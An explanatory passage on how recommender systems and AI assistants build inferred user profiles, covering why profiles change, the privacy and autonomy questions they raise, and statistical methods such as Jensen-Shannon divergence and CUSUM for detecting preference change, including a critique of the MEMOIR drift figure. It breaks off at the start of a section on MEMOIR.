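# Detecting changes in user preferences, and what inferred profiles mean for privacy and autonomy

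## What an inferred profile is and why it changes

An inferred profile is a computer system's record of what it has concluded about a person's interests or traits from their behaviour or conversation. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products to show someone, have long depended on such profiles, and AI assistants now build them too. The person writes almost none of the profile themselves; the system bases it on what they watched, skipped, bought or typed, and revises it as more data comes in.

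Many systems store an inferred profile as a list of numbers that no human could interpret. Others use words or named features that a person can inspect, which makes it a readable profile. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a page with such a profile, where users can see a summary of the topics the app lists as their main interests and type in what they want to see more or less of. In April 2026 the company extended this feature from short videos to the app's Explore section.

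An inferred profile can change even when the person has not. Whether or not the profile is accurate, a company holds it and acts on it, which raises questions about privacy and about people's control over their own preferences.

### How behaviour becomes a profile

Nora, an invented user, spends half an hour most evenings on a short-video app. In January she watches pasta recipes and films about long train journeys. By June most of the videos she finishes are about babies, including sleep routines, pram reviews and a paediatrician answering questions. Over the same months she buys unscented lotion and vitamins from an online shop, and asks a chatbot for dinners without soft cheese. At some point in the spring, the app changes its record of her from "cooking, travel" to "parenting, cooking".

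The app receives each event as a row of data containing the item, a description of it (often just hashtags), what Nora did, and when. Some of her actions are explicit signals, which express a view of the item, such as a like or a save. Others are implicit signals, which she does not intend as feedback, such as watching to the end or scrolling past. Implicit signals are far more common. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, reports that only about 5% of signals in its underlying data from Meta are explicit.

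The 5% figure describes composite users of one company's platform. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta made the underlying dataset by pooling the 30-day histories of ten or more people with similar interests, shuffling them, and drawing artificial users from the pool. The figure also depends on the paper's decision to count a click as explicit, although someone who opens a video to find out what it is has hardly given an opinion of it.

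Skips are the hardest signal to interpret. Nora may swipe past a risotto video because she dislikes risotto, because she has already seen three, or because her train has arrived. Fostiropoulos and colleagues give a similar example: a user who skips several cooking videos may still like cooking if she responds well to other food content. They also warn that factors other than a user's interests affect engagement, including an item's position in a list, the time of day and the quality of the filming.

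Systems therefore combine many weak signals before inferring an interest. Fostiropoulos and colleagues use a counting rule to check the interests that a language model proposes. An interest is accepted if it has no more than three skips and at least two explicit positive signals, at least three implicit positive signals, or a sufficient mix of the two. In their example, a user has watched two cooking videos for at least thirty seconds each, skipped two others and liked none, so "Italian cooking" is rejected. Other systems weigh the evidence differently, and many never describe a user's interests in words.

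Purchases and chat messages provide other kinds of evidence about Nora's preferences. Because a purchase costs money, it is a firmer sign that she wanted the item, though she may have wanted it for somebody else. A chat message is in her own words, but it is usually about a task and mentions her only in passing.

Feeds use profiles to rank posts, shops use them to suggest products, advertisers use them to choose an audience, and assistants with memory use them to tailor answers. These uses increasingly overlap. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements in most regions. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that the change covers the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the company's smart glasses. TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* includes Meta's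 own example, in which the company learns from a chat about hiking that the user is interested in hiking.

### Stated, revealed and inferred preferences

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly as any conscious or automatic mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking something. Nobody can observe these processes directly, so researchers rely on proxies.

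A stated preference is what a person says she wants. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. An inferred preference is a system's estimate of what she wants, and it can go beyond what she has said or chosen because systems also use data about other people. Collaborative filtering, a common technique, predicts that she will like what users with similar behaviour liked, so her profile can contain an interest in baby carriers before she has ever looked at one.

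Each of these can be inaccurate. People do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question sways them. Even a star rating varies with the rater's mood, the available reference points and how long ago she watched the film, according to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023). *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that users often know too little about the available items to have fully formed preferences. For example, Nora probably had no view on prams in January.

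Choices are also imperfect evidence of what people want, because people choose only among the options they have and do not always choose well. Suppose Nora watches arguments about infant sleep training until one in the morning. She may want to keep watching, or she may want to be asleep but be bad at stopping. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showing that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what someone wants and how rationally she pursues it, unless the observer adds assumptions about what counts as good for her. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Recommender systems mostly collect evidence of revealed preferences.

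### Four reasons a profile changes

A profile change is any difference between what a system records about a person at two times, whatever its cause. At least four things could have moved Nora's record towards parenting.

**Her wants changed.** She is expecting a child, or has decided she would like one, and the subject now interests her in a way it did not in January. Of the four causes, only this one is a preference shift, a real change in what the person wants.

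**Her circumstances changed for a while.** Nora's sister has moved in with a newborn until the autumn, and Nora does some of the night feeds. She needs the sleep advice now and will drop the subject the week they leave. Jiang and colleagues separate lasting preferences from short-term interests that end with a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a summer with a baby can leave someone with a lasting interest in child development. In June, Nora can't know whether that will happen to her, and the app can't infer it.

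**The system showed her different things.** Suppose the app showed Nora 40 parenting videos in January and she finished 4, then showed her 200 in June and she finished 20. She finished five times as many videos, but still only one in ten of those she was shown. Dividing the number finished by the number shown accounts for this, but that rate will also rise if the system gets better at picking parenting videos, even when her interest in the subject has not grown.

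Exposure can also change what Nora wants. Franklin and colleagues stress that people often do a thing first and then come to like it. If Nora first watched the videos because they were there, and by June really wants them, she has undergone an induced preference shift, a change in preference caused by the system's own choices of what to show or say.

**A profile can change because the measurement was noisy or was redesigned.** A friend may have borrowed the user's phone for an evening, or the company may have split "family" into three categories or replaced the model that writes the profile. Meta's decision to count conversations is a redesign. If a user was already chatting about hiking when those chats began to count on 16 December, her profile could show a new interest overnight even though she had done nothing new.

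All four explanations can produce the same log data. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe this problem in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. When a system keeps learning while it recommends, an observer can hardly tell whether the system came to know its users better, their tastes changed, or it trained them to behave in ways that score well on its objective.

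More clicks of the same kind do not help much with this. A record of everything the app showed Nora, including what she ignored, helps show whether exposure explains the change. Running the old method on the new data shows whether a redesign does, and waiting until the autumn gives some evidence about whether the sister was the cause. One can also ask Nora. Ashton and Franklin imagine a system that has concluded from someone's behaviour that he likes 1970s musicals. The system tells him so, and if he says the description does not fit him, it treats the episode as an anomaly instead of a drastic change in taste. His answer has the usual faults of a stated preference, but its errors come from a different source than those in the log.

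### Remembering a fact and inferring one

Inferred profiles are harder to delimit for assistants because people also tell them things directly. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from inference. It defines a memory as a fact that the system extracts from what the user said, word for word or in paraphrase, and brings back later. An inference is a conclusion that the user never stated.

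Their example is Alice, who asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave. If she writes that she woke up with a fever again, "recurring fever" is a memory. A model that concludes she may have a continuing health problem, or may feel under pressure to work while ill, is making an inference. A model can plausibly guess her role, her relationship with her manager and something about her health even from the request alone. The email contains very little of this, so the model fills in the rest from general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their bosses.

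Nora's question about dinners works the same way. "Avoids soft cheese" is a memory, while "pregnant" is an inference that could be false even if the memory is true, since plenty of people avoid soft cheese. Deleting the memory might not remove the inference, because the system may store it separately or reach it again from the vitamins. Some privacy researchers use "inference" for both, but the distinction matters because people more or less remember what they said and have much less idea what someone could conclude from it. In a profile built from viewing alone, nearly everything is inference, because the viewer has stated nothing.

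### Privacy as contextual integrity

If Nora is pregnant, she has told neither the shop nor the app. If privacy means secrecy, it is hard to say what either has done wrong, since she gave them her purchase and viewing data herself. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed judging privacy instead by whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes this theory, calls it one of the dominant theories of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

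The theory describes a flow of information by five features. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists them as the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", which is the condition on which the information passes (for example, in confidence, with consent, or because the law requires it). If Nora tells her doctor about a pregnancy in confidence, the flow follows the norm. If the doctor's office sells the same fact to a pram company, the recipient and the condition have both changed, and the flow breaches the norm. A breach can still be acceptable, because new practices can be good. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the established norm, then weighs the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting, such as medical care, which works badly if patients are afraid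 to talk.

Inference raises a harder problem, because it is unclear which norms apply to a conclusion drawn from data. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Shoppers may accept that a store knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that norms about pregnancy apply however someone learns of it. She therefore rejects the common business assumption that anyone who lawfully holds purchase records may infer anything from them and treat the inferences under the same rules as the purchases. Norms about pregnancy may even justify tighter limits on data about toiletries and vitamins, given what those purchases reveal.

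She concedes two gaps. The five features leave out what the recipient does with the information, and she now thinks "use" may need to be a sixth. This matters for Nora, whose app might use the same profile to rank recipes and to sell advertising. The deeper gap is that a mouse click or a bare location reading has no obvious meaning, so no social norm has developed around it. The theory therefore covers neither, even though clicks are much of the data that feeds have to work with.

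### Autonomy

A profile can also affect what a person later wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself, which requires both competence (the capacity for rational thought and self-control) and desires that are in some sense one's own. On an influential account, a desire is a person's own if she can reflect on it and endorse it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this through second-order desires, in which a person wants something and also wants that desire to be the one that moves her to act. At one in the morning, Nora wants the next video and wishes she did not, but the log records only that she watched it. Ashton and Franklin call a desire like this a guilty pleasure, and argue that a recommender respects a user's autonomy only if it takes such preferences about preferences into account.

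The endorsement account has well-known difficulties. If endorsing a desire means merely admitting that one has it, an addict who admits to a craving counts as autonomous. If it means approving of the desire, people are not autonomous with respect to traits that are plainly theirs but that they dislike. The reflection that endorses a desire may also be a product of pressure or manipulation, and would then need a further check, which leads to a regress. Some philosophers respond by also asking how the person came to have the desire.

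The difference matters for an induced preference shift. Suppose the feed did lead Nora to care about parenting, and she is glad when she thinks about it. Her autonomy is intact if present endorsement is enough, but if history counts, her autonomy depends on how the feed changed her preferences, particularly whether it manipulated her. On most accounts, manipulation means bypassing or exploiting someone's judgement instead of engaging it. Franklin and colleagues lean towards the view that history counts. They argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and that someone can approve of her new preferences and still object to how she acquired them.

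## Measuring change between time windows

Asking whether a feed changed Nora's preferences only makes sense if her behaviour changed by more than it normally varies from month to month. Checking this usually takes four steps. An analyst divides her history into time windows, such as calendar months, and turns each window into a distribution, which is the share of her activity in each category. The analyst then measures the distance between two distributions and tests whether it is larger than chance would produce if nothing had changed.

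### Comparing two months

Suppose Nora finishes 20 videos in January, of which 12 are about cooking, 6 about travel and 2 about parenting. In June she finishes another 20, of which 6 are about cooking, 4 about travel and 10 about parenting. Cooking's share has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 and travel's from 0.3 to 0.2, while parenting's has risen from 0.1 to 0.5.

A common measure of the gap is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It builds on entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain someone would be about the category of the next video:

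H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A person who only watches cooking has an entropy of 0, and one who splits her time evenly between two categories has an entropy of 1 bit. To get the JSD of two distributions p and q, average them into a mixture m, then subtract the average entropy of the two from the entropy of the mixture:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

Nora's mixture is 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, which has an entropy of 1.539 bits. The entropies for January and June are 1.295 and 1.485 bits, which average 1.390. The JSD is the difference, about 0.149 bits, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no category in common).

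*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) explains how to interpret this number. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose January or June, picks one of Nora's videos from that month, and tells a friend only its category. The friend starts with one bit of uncertainty about the month, and hearing the category removes 0.149 bits of it on average.

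Unlike the JSD, the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite as soon as a category appears in one window and never in the other. It works badly on real data because most new interests begin this way.

The JSD is also a sum over categories, so an analyst can see how much each category contributed to the change. Parenting contributes 0.105 of Nora's 0.149 bits, cooking 0.037 and travel 0.007. In *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention*, Weile and Sekara (2025) break down changes in Danish library borrowing the same way, using 136 million loans by almost 3 million people. The 100 titles that contributed most accounted for only about 10% of the change, so most of it came from small changes in borrowing across thousands of less popular books.

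The JSD depends on which categories are used. If Nora switches from pasta recipes to baby purées, a scheme with a single "cooking" category shows no change, but a scheme that separates the two shows one. A formula from DeDeo and colleagues implies that splitting a category can raise the JSD but never lower it, so JSDs from different category schemes are not comparable.

### Ruling out chance

Even with fixed tastes, two samples of 20 videos would rarely match exactly. A likelihood-ratio test compares two explanations of the data: either one distribution produced both months, or each month had its own. Separate distributions always fit at least as well, so the question is how much better they fit. The JSD already contains the answer, because, as *Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences* (2009) explains, it corresponds to the log ratio of the two likelihoods.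 With N events in the two windows together, the test statistic is:

G = 2 × N × ln 2 × JSD

When the windows differ in size, the mixture must weight each one by its number of events. For Nora, G is 2 × 40 × 0.693 × 0.149, or about 8.26. If nothing had changed, G would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories. It would then exceed 8.26 about 1.6% of the time, so p is about 0.016.

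Suppose Nora finished only 10 videos in each month, in the same proportions. The JSD is still 0.149, but G halves to 4.13 and p rises to about 0.13, so the same measured change is now weak evidence instead of fairly good evidence. The chi-square approximation is also less reliable with so few videos. A permutation test avoids the approximation by pooling the 20 videos, splitting them at random into two groups of 10 many times, and counting how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real months did.

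Both versions assume that each video is a separate choice. That is doubtful for a feed, where someone curious about a topic can watch several similar videos in one evening. If Nora watched in sittings of four and each sitting was one decision, she would have the equivalent of 5 separate choices per month, and p would be about 0.36. Shuffling whole sittings instead of single videos corrects most of this problem.

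A small p-value also doesn't guarantee a large change. For a very heavy user with 2,000 events in each window, a JSD of 0.002 gives a p-value of about 0.004, although nobody would notice the difference in what that person watches. The JSD and the p-value are worth reporting together.

### Why sparse windows mislead

Many studies report the average JSD across users without any statistical test. This is misleading when windows hold few events, because chance differences between two samples can push the JSD above zero but never below it. Even if Nora's tastes had not changed, two samples of 20 videos would give an average JSD of about 0.04.

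The problem is worst with one event per window. Each window has a share of 1 in one category and 0 in the rest, so the JSD is 0 if the two events are in the same category and 1 if they are not. If someone likes five categories equally and her tastes never change, the chance that her two events are in the same category is one in five, so her expected JSD is 0.8. The table gives the expected JSD for people with even, unchanging tastes and different amounts of data.

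| Events in each window | Five categories | Ten categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Noise alone produces every number in the table. Real people have uneven tastes, which lowers the numbers somewhat. For example, someone with Nora's January shares and one event per window would average 0.54.

Statistical corrections help when there is a moderate amount of data. DeDeo and colleagues use the bootstrap to correct the observed JSD. They draw many new samples from the observed data, measure how much the samples' average JSD exceeds the observed JSD, and subtract that excess from the observed value. They recommend this method when a sample has at least as many events as there are categories. It can't correct for a window with only one event, because every resample is that same event and the estimated bias is zero.

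Comparing individual items instead of categories makes the problem worse, since a few items are very popular and most are rare. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias for word counts, which are distributed in the same way. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) shows that in such data the bias can shrink more slowly than the sample grows. For example, if an item's popularity is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the data only halves the bias. Weile and Sekara's catalogue had more than 750,000 titles, so they compared groups of readers using only each group's 10,000 most popular books and applied a bootstrap correction.

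### Amazon reviews and the figure of 0.795

*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) is a recommender system that summarises a person's Amazon reviews month by month. Using data on electronics and clothing, Bae reports a mean JSD of 0.795 between the categories of adjacent months. Bae concludes that preference change is pervasive and that nearly all users would benefit from a system that models it.

The figure is almost exactly what the person with five unchanging interests would score with one review per window, so the number of reviews per window matters a great deal. Bae keeps users with at least five reviews and reports 569,397 monthly windows for 99,355 users, an average of 5.7 each, but does not report the total number of reviews. *GrIT* (Shyam, Kagita and colleagues, 2026) uses three other parts of the same Amazon collection, also with a minimum of five reviews per user. Its totals work out at 8.1 reviews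 per user for industrial and scientific products, 8.6 for video games and 12.5 for CDs and vinyl. If Bae's users wrote similar numbers of reviews, they would average roughly 1.4 to 2.2 per window.

The unfiltered data in McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews'23* don't suggest that people rate clothing or electronics often. From May 1996 to September 2023, the dataset lists 66.0 million ratings from 22.6 million users for clothing and 43.9 million from 18.3 million users for electronics, which is fewer than three ratings per person on average in each category.

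At about two reviews per window, a person with ten equally liked categories and no change in preferences would score 0.81. The score therefore also depends on the number of categories, which Bae does not report. With only two categories, chance alone could not bring the average above 0.5, so 0.795 would be good evidence of something other than chance. With ten or more, it could be mostly noise. The figure does support the claim that a person's reviews in consecutive months usually fall in different categories. That could easily happen without any change of taste, since someone who has just bought headphones may not need another pair for years.

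Bae uses two other drift measures, and both have similar problems:

- **Rating drift** is the variance of a user's average star rating across windows, which Bae uses to capture changes in satisfaction. Suppose a user gives three stars half the time and five stars the other half, at random. With one review per window, her expected rating drift is 1.0. With ten per window it is 0.1, although she is just as satisfied as before.
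- **Novelty rate** is the share of items in a window that the user has not interacted with in any earlier window. Its mean is 92.2% and its median is 100%. But people seldom review the same product twice, so a committed runner who reviews a different pair of running shoes every spring would have a novelty rate of 100%.

Bae rescales each measure to run from 0 for the lowest user to 1 for the highest, and averages the three into a composite score. Since the median novelty rate is the maximum possible, at least half of all users get a third of a point from novelty alone and cannot score near zero. This weakens Bae's argument that the absence of users near zero confirms that everyone's preferences change. Bae also uses the composite to sort people into high-, medium- and low-drift groups before comparing recommenders, and some of the "high-drift" users may just be people who write few reviews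 a month.

To find out how much of the 0.795 reflects real change, we can shuffle the dates of each user's reviews, keeping the number in each window the same, and recompute the JSD. If the JSD is higher for the true order than for the shuffled order, the difference is evidence of change over time. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for 4,997 users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Neighbouring items in a user's history had a mean similarity of 0.630, against about 0.24 after shuffling. This is much stronger evidence that Taobao users go through phases than a high average difference between windows would be, though some of the similarity may come from the site displaying similar products together.

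### How long a window should be

The obvious remedy for sparse windows is to make them longer. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of doing this for listeners on the streaming service Deezer. For each listener, it takes the most-played artists in a period and lists up to 15 of those artists' most-played tracks. It then compares the lists from a shorter and a longer period using Jaccard similarity, the number of tracks on both lists divided by the number of different tracks across the two. Two lists of 15 that share 10 tracks have a similarity of 10/20, or 0.5.

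The overlap rose with the length of the window. The researchers describe preferences as relatively unstable at 30 and 90 days and close to a plateau at 180 and 365. Some of that rise probably comes from the windows sharing more of the same days. If both windows end on the same day, the longer one contains the shorter, and 180 days is about half of a year, while 7 days is less than a quarter of a month.

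A stable profile can also be inaccurate. Suppose Nora watches the same amount every month, but her viewing switched from the January pattern to the June pattern on 1 April. At the end of June, a 12-month window would put cooking at 53% and parenting at 20%, a very stable profile that is three months out of date. Longer windows mix more interests together. In the Taobao data, the average similarity of items within a window fell from 0.630 for windows of 2 items to 0.444 for windows of 20.

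I don't think any one window length suits every service, so a sensible analysis tries several and reports whether the conclusion holds. Weile and Sekara did this and found the same patterns with windows other than months. Another option is to give each window a fixed number of events. Every comparison then has roughly the same noise, though 20 events might cover two days for one user and a year for another.

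### Giving recent events more weight

A system can also avoid a sharp cutoff between windows by keeping the whole history and giving older events less weight. In Shyam and colleagues' model, each step back in a user's sequence multiplies an event's weight by 1 − α, where α is the decay rate. The half-life, the number of steps after which the weight has halved, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − α). The model uses a decay rate of 0.01 for the whole sequence, which gives a half-life of 69 events, and 0.05 for a separate window of the last five items, which gives a half-life of 13.5 events.

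For most users, these settings give recent events little extra weight. The model processes at most 50 items at a time, and the oldest of 50 still has 61% of the weight of the newest. For a user with 12 reviews, the oldest has 90%. Most of the model's emphasis on the recent past must come from the separate five-item window or from other parts of the network.

A much shorter half-life brings back the sparse-window problem. With a half-life of three events, the weighted average of a long history is about as noisy as a plain average of nine events. A half-life can also be measured in calendar time. With a half-life of 30 days, a video from 90 days ago gets one-eighth the weight of one from today.

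Fading weights determine how much an old event counts, but not how certain the system should be about a user's interests. *Streaming Recommender Systems* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) models those interests as a random walk, meaning that they constantly shift a little in unpredictable directions. The model's uncertainty about a user grows in proportion to the time since her last event. If Nora stops using the app for four months, the model's estimate of her interests stays the same but becomes less certain, so the first few videos she watches after the break change her profile more than they would have without it.

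### Detecting a change as it happens

Comparing January with June finds a change after the fact. Online change detection checks for a change after each event. The classic algorithm is CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose the app needs to detect as soon as possible whether parenting videos have risen from 10% to 50% of the videos Nora finishes.

1. Score each finished video by how much likelier it is under the new share than under the old one. A parenting video scores ln(0.5/0.1), or +1.61, and any other video scores ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59.
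2. Add the score to a running total. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, in this case 5.
4. Estimate that the change began with the first video after the total was last at zero.

| Video | Topic | Score | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooking | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | Parenting | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Travel | −0.59 | 1.02 |
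| 4 | Parenting | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 5 | Parenting | +1.61 | 4.24 |
| 6 | Cooking | −0.59 | 3.65 |
| 7 | Parenting | +1.61 | 5.26 (alarm) |

Without the reset, Nora's years of watching pasta videos would build up a large negative total, which the parenting videos would have to cancel before the algorithm could detect the change. Once the total reaches 5.26, the algorithm dates the change to video 2.

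A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A standard result guarantees that, if nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least eʰ events for a threshold of h. For a threshold of 5, that minimum is 148 videos, or about seven months at Nora's rate. After a real change, the total rises by an average of 0.51 per video, so detection takes about ten videos. Raising the threshold to 7 increases the minimum average wait for a false alarm to four and a half years and the detection time to about 14 videos. *X-BCD* (2026) describes a system that looks for behavioural changes in smart-home sensor data, but only over completed periods, and notes that an online version would have to settle this trade-off.

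CUSUM in this form needs to know the old and new shares in advance. Three other methods need less:

- **Page-Hinkley** uses the running average so far as its baseline. It adds up how far each event exceeds that average, minus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest point.
- **ADWIN**, or adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent events and tries different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance allows, it drops the older part. The window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change.
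- **Bayesian change-point detection** keeps a probability for every possible number of events since the last change, and updates all of them with each new event. Its output is a probability, such as 80% that the current phase began within the last ten videos. Adams and MacKay published a well-known online version in 2007, which *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) cites in work on software performance.

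Faster versions are still appearing, and *focus and focus-cpt* (2026) provides some as software for R and Python. Missed changes can cause problems for all of these methods. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) points out that after a missed change, the "before" data become a mixture of two periods. If the app misses Nora's move from 10% to 50% parenting and learns a new baseline from equal amounts of both periods, it will set her normal level at 30%, and a later return to 10% will look half as large as it is.

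Some systems adjust a profile gradually instead of relying on one alarm. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers each day, registers a change in interest only after sustained evidence in a consistent direction, and it limits how much any topic's weight can change in one round. With a cap of 0.05, the weight for parenting would need at least eight rounds to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. One evening of unusual activity therefore has little effect, but the profile will lag behind a real and sudden change, such as a pregnancy.

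### Changes that come back

Some changes in preference repeat. *Drift-Aware Multimodal User Representation Learning* (2026) describes a user who alternates between news and politics over 12 windows. Comparing adjacent windows would show a change almost every time, even though the user's interests are nearly constant when any two adjacent windows are taken together. Bae acknowledges that people who switch between summer and winter clothes violate an assumption in MEMOIR's training, which favours changes that continue in the same direction.

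Weile and Sekara separate seasonal from lasting change in Danish library data by comparing each month with both the previous month and a fixed starting month, May 2021. The month-to-month JSD was nearly constant apart from small peaks around Christmas, mostly due to children's Christmas books that return every year. The JSD from the starting month kept growing, with the same winter peaks on top. Comparing only adjacent months would have missed this cumulative change, because each monthly change was about as small as the last.

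The pattern was regular enough that the JSD between two months of one year predicted the JSD between the same two months of the next with an average error below 10%. A service could use such a forecast to judge whether the change between January and June was unusual for that time of year. For one person, the simplest check is to compare this December with last December, which requires the service to have kept two years of data.

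These figures describe a whole population, and the popular titles can change while every reader's taste stays the same. A devoted crime reader, for example, borrows a different crime novel each month. Broader features may drift much less than titles do. *ELBO_TDS* (2025), which examines data from a large working recommender, reports that short-term fluctuations were prominent but added up to little over time.

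### Testing many times

Nora's p-value of 0.016 would be fair evidence if someone had decided beforehand to compare only January with June. An app that compares every pair of adjacent months for a year runs 11 tests. If the tests are treated as independent and each uses a 5% threshold, a user whose preferences haven't changed has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0045, and Nora's result would not meet that threshold.

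Searching for the best place to cut a history also involves repeated testing, because the largest gap over all possible cuts will be large even in random data. Geneticists met this problem when dividing DNA into stretches of different composition. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences*, by Azad, Rao and colleagues, describes a correction that raises the chi-square probability for one cut to the power of the effective number of independent cuts, estimated from simulations. If an unchanged sequence has a 98.4% chance of staying below a given JSD at one cut, and there are effectively ten independent cuts, its chance of staying below that value at all of them is only 85%.

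Testing many users multiplies the errors again. Among a million people who have not changed, a 5% threshold flags about 50,000. A company that only wants to adjust rankings slightly may accept these errors, but one that labels flagged users "probably pregnant" should be much more concerned. It could control the false discovery rate (the expected share of flagged users who did not really change) instead of the error rate for each person.

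### Accounting for what the app showed

The calculations so far use only the videos Nora finished. Suppose the log also contains the 100 videos the app showed her each month.

| Category | January: finished / shown | June: finished / shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 12 / 60 | 6 / 30 |
| Travel | 6 / 30 | 4 / 20 |
| Parenting | 2 / 10 | 10 / 50 |

She finished exactly one in five videos in every category in both months. The JSD of 0.149 and the p-value of 0.016 are still correct, and what she watched did change. But her response to each topic stayed the same, so the whole change came from what the app showed her.

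The basic correction replaces Nora's shares with these finishing rates, rescaled to add up to 1. This estimates what her shares would have been if the app had shown her equal amounts of each category. Her corrected share is a third for each category in both months, so the corrected JSD is zero.

The correction depends on the record of what the app showed. Nora saw only 10 parenting videos in January and finished 2, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A category the app never showed has no rate. A rate can also rise only because the app got better at picking videos. To avoid this, a service can fill a small share of slots at random from a fixed pool and compare her responses to those slots over time, though she will then see some videos she doesn't care for.

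Many public datasets lack the information needed for even the basic correction. McAuley Lab's description of its Amazon collection lists reviews, product details and links between products, but no record of what Amazon showed each person. Weile and Sekara could check availability only indirectly. Libraries own a limited number of printed copies, so a change in loans might reflect what was on the shelf, but the drift was nearly identical for digital books, which never run out. Shortages are therefore an unlikely explanation, but recommendations, which Danish libraries also use, could still have had an effect.

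Correcting for exposure does not, and should not, remove a preference shift that the feed caused. If months of parenting videos had led Nora to finish 40% of them instead of 20%, the corrected JSD would rise above zero because her response would have changed. Finding out whether the feed was responsible would require comparing her with similar people who saw fewer of those videos.

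## Tests of systems that try to follow changing preferences

A system that follows changing preferences has to notice that a user's behaviour has changed, work out what the user wants now, and act on it. Researchers mostly test this in two ways. With recommenders, they hide the end of a person's recorded history and see how well the system predicts it. With AI assistants, they usually invent a history in which a preference changes at a known point, then ask a question whose best answer depends on the new preference. Recorded histories come from real people, but researchers don't know whether or when those people's preferences changed, as they do with invented histories.

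### Recommenders that take time into account

Matrix factorisation, a standard technique since the 2000s, gives each user and each item a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. In the basic version a user's list is fixed, so a film rated five years ago counts as much as one rated last week. In 2009 Yehuda Koren published TimeSVD++, in which the user's numbers vary with the date. They have a stable part, a part that drifts gradually, and a part specific to each day, which can account for a bad mood or an evening when someone else used the account. The model also allows for drift in how generously a person rates, because someone who starts giving four stars where she used to give three may like the same films as before.

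Later systems often separate a user's short-term interests from long-term ones. For example, *Drift-Aware Multimodal User Representation Learning* describes a system that applies one network to a user's latest posts on X and another to a much longer span of posts, then merges the results. The system learns from interest labels that GPT-5.1 assigned to batches of 30 posts. GPT-5.1 labelled each batch with up to two earlier batches as context, so the labels probably vary less over time than the posts do.

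*Effectiveness of LLMs in Temporal User Profiling for Recommendation* (Sabouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split to written profiles. GPT-4o-mini reads a person's Amazon history twice, once to summarize her recent interests and once to summarize her lasting ones. A second model turns each summary into numbers, and the system learns how much weight to give each, such as 70% to the recent summary and 30% to the lasting one.

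The system helped more with films and television than with video games. For films and television, its top ten suggestions contained 1.32% of the items that people went on to choose, against 1.13% for a simple average of their past items, a relative gain of 17%. For video games, the figures were 6.65% and 6.45%, a gain of 3%. The researchers also tried splitting the history into recent and older parts without writing any summaries. For games, this simpler method did better than the language model on three of four measures, so the benefit came mostly from splitting the history rather than from describing it in words.

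One proposed explanation is that less active people have more stable preferences, so a short-term summary adds less. The average profile had 11.8 items for films but only 4.6 for games. A simpler explanation is that four or five purchases are too few to show a change, and the two summaries describe nearly the same items.

Further tests on the film data support separating short-term from long-term preferences. The two summaries together placed 2.23% of the chosen items in the top 20, compared with 1.99% for the simple average. Either summary alone did slightly worse than the average, and a single general summary also did worse, at 1.78%. But some of the gain may come from two summaries holding more text than one. A test with two general summaries would show how much comes from separating the periods.

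### MEMOIR and the direction of change

Bae's recommender, MEMOIR, tries to model where a person's preferences are heading as well as where they are. It works in four steps:

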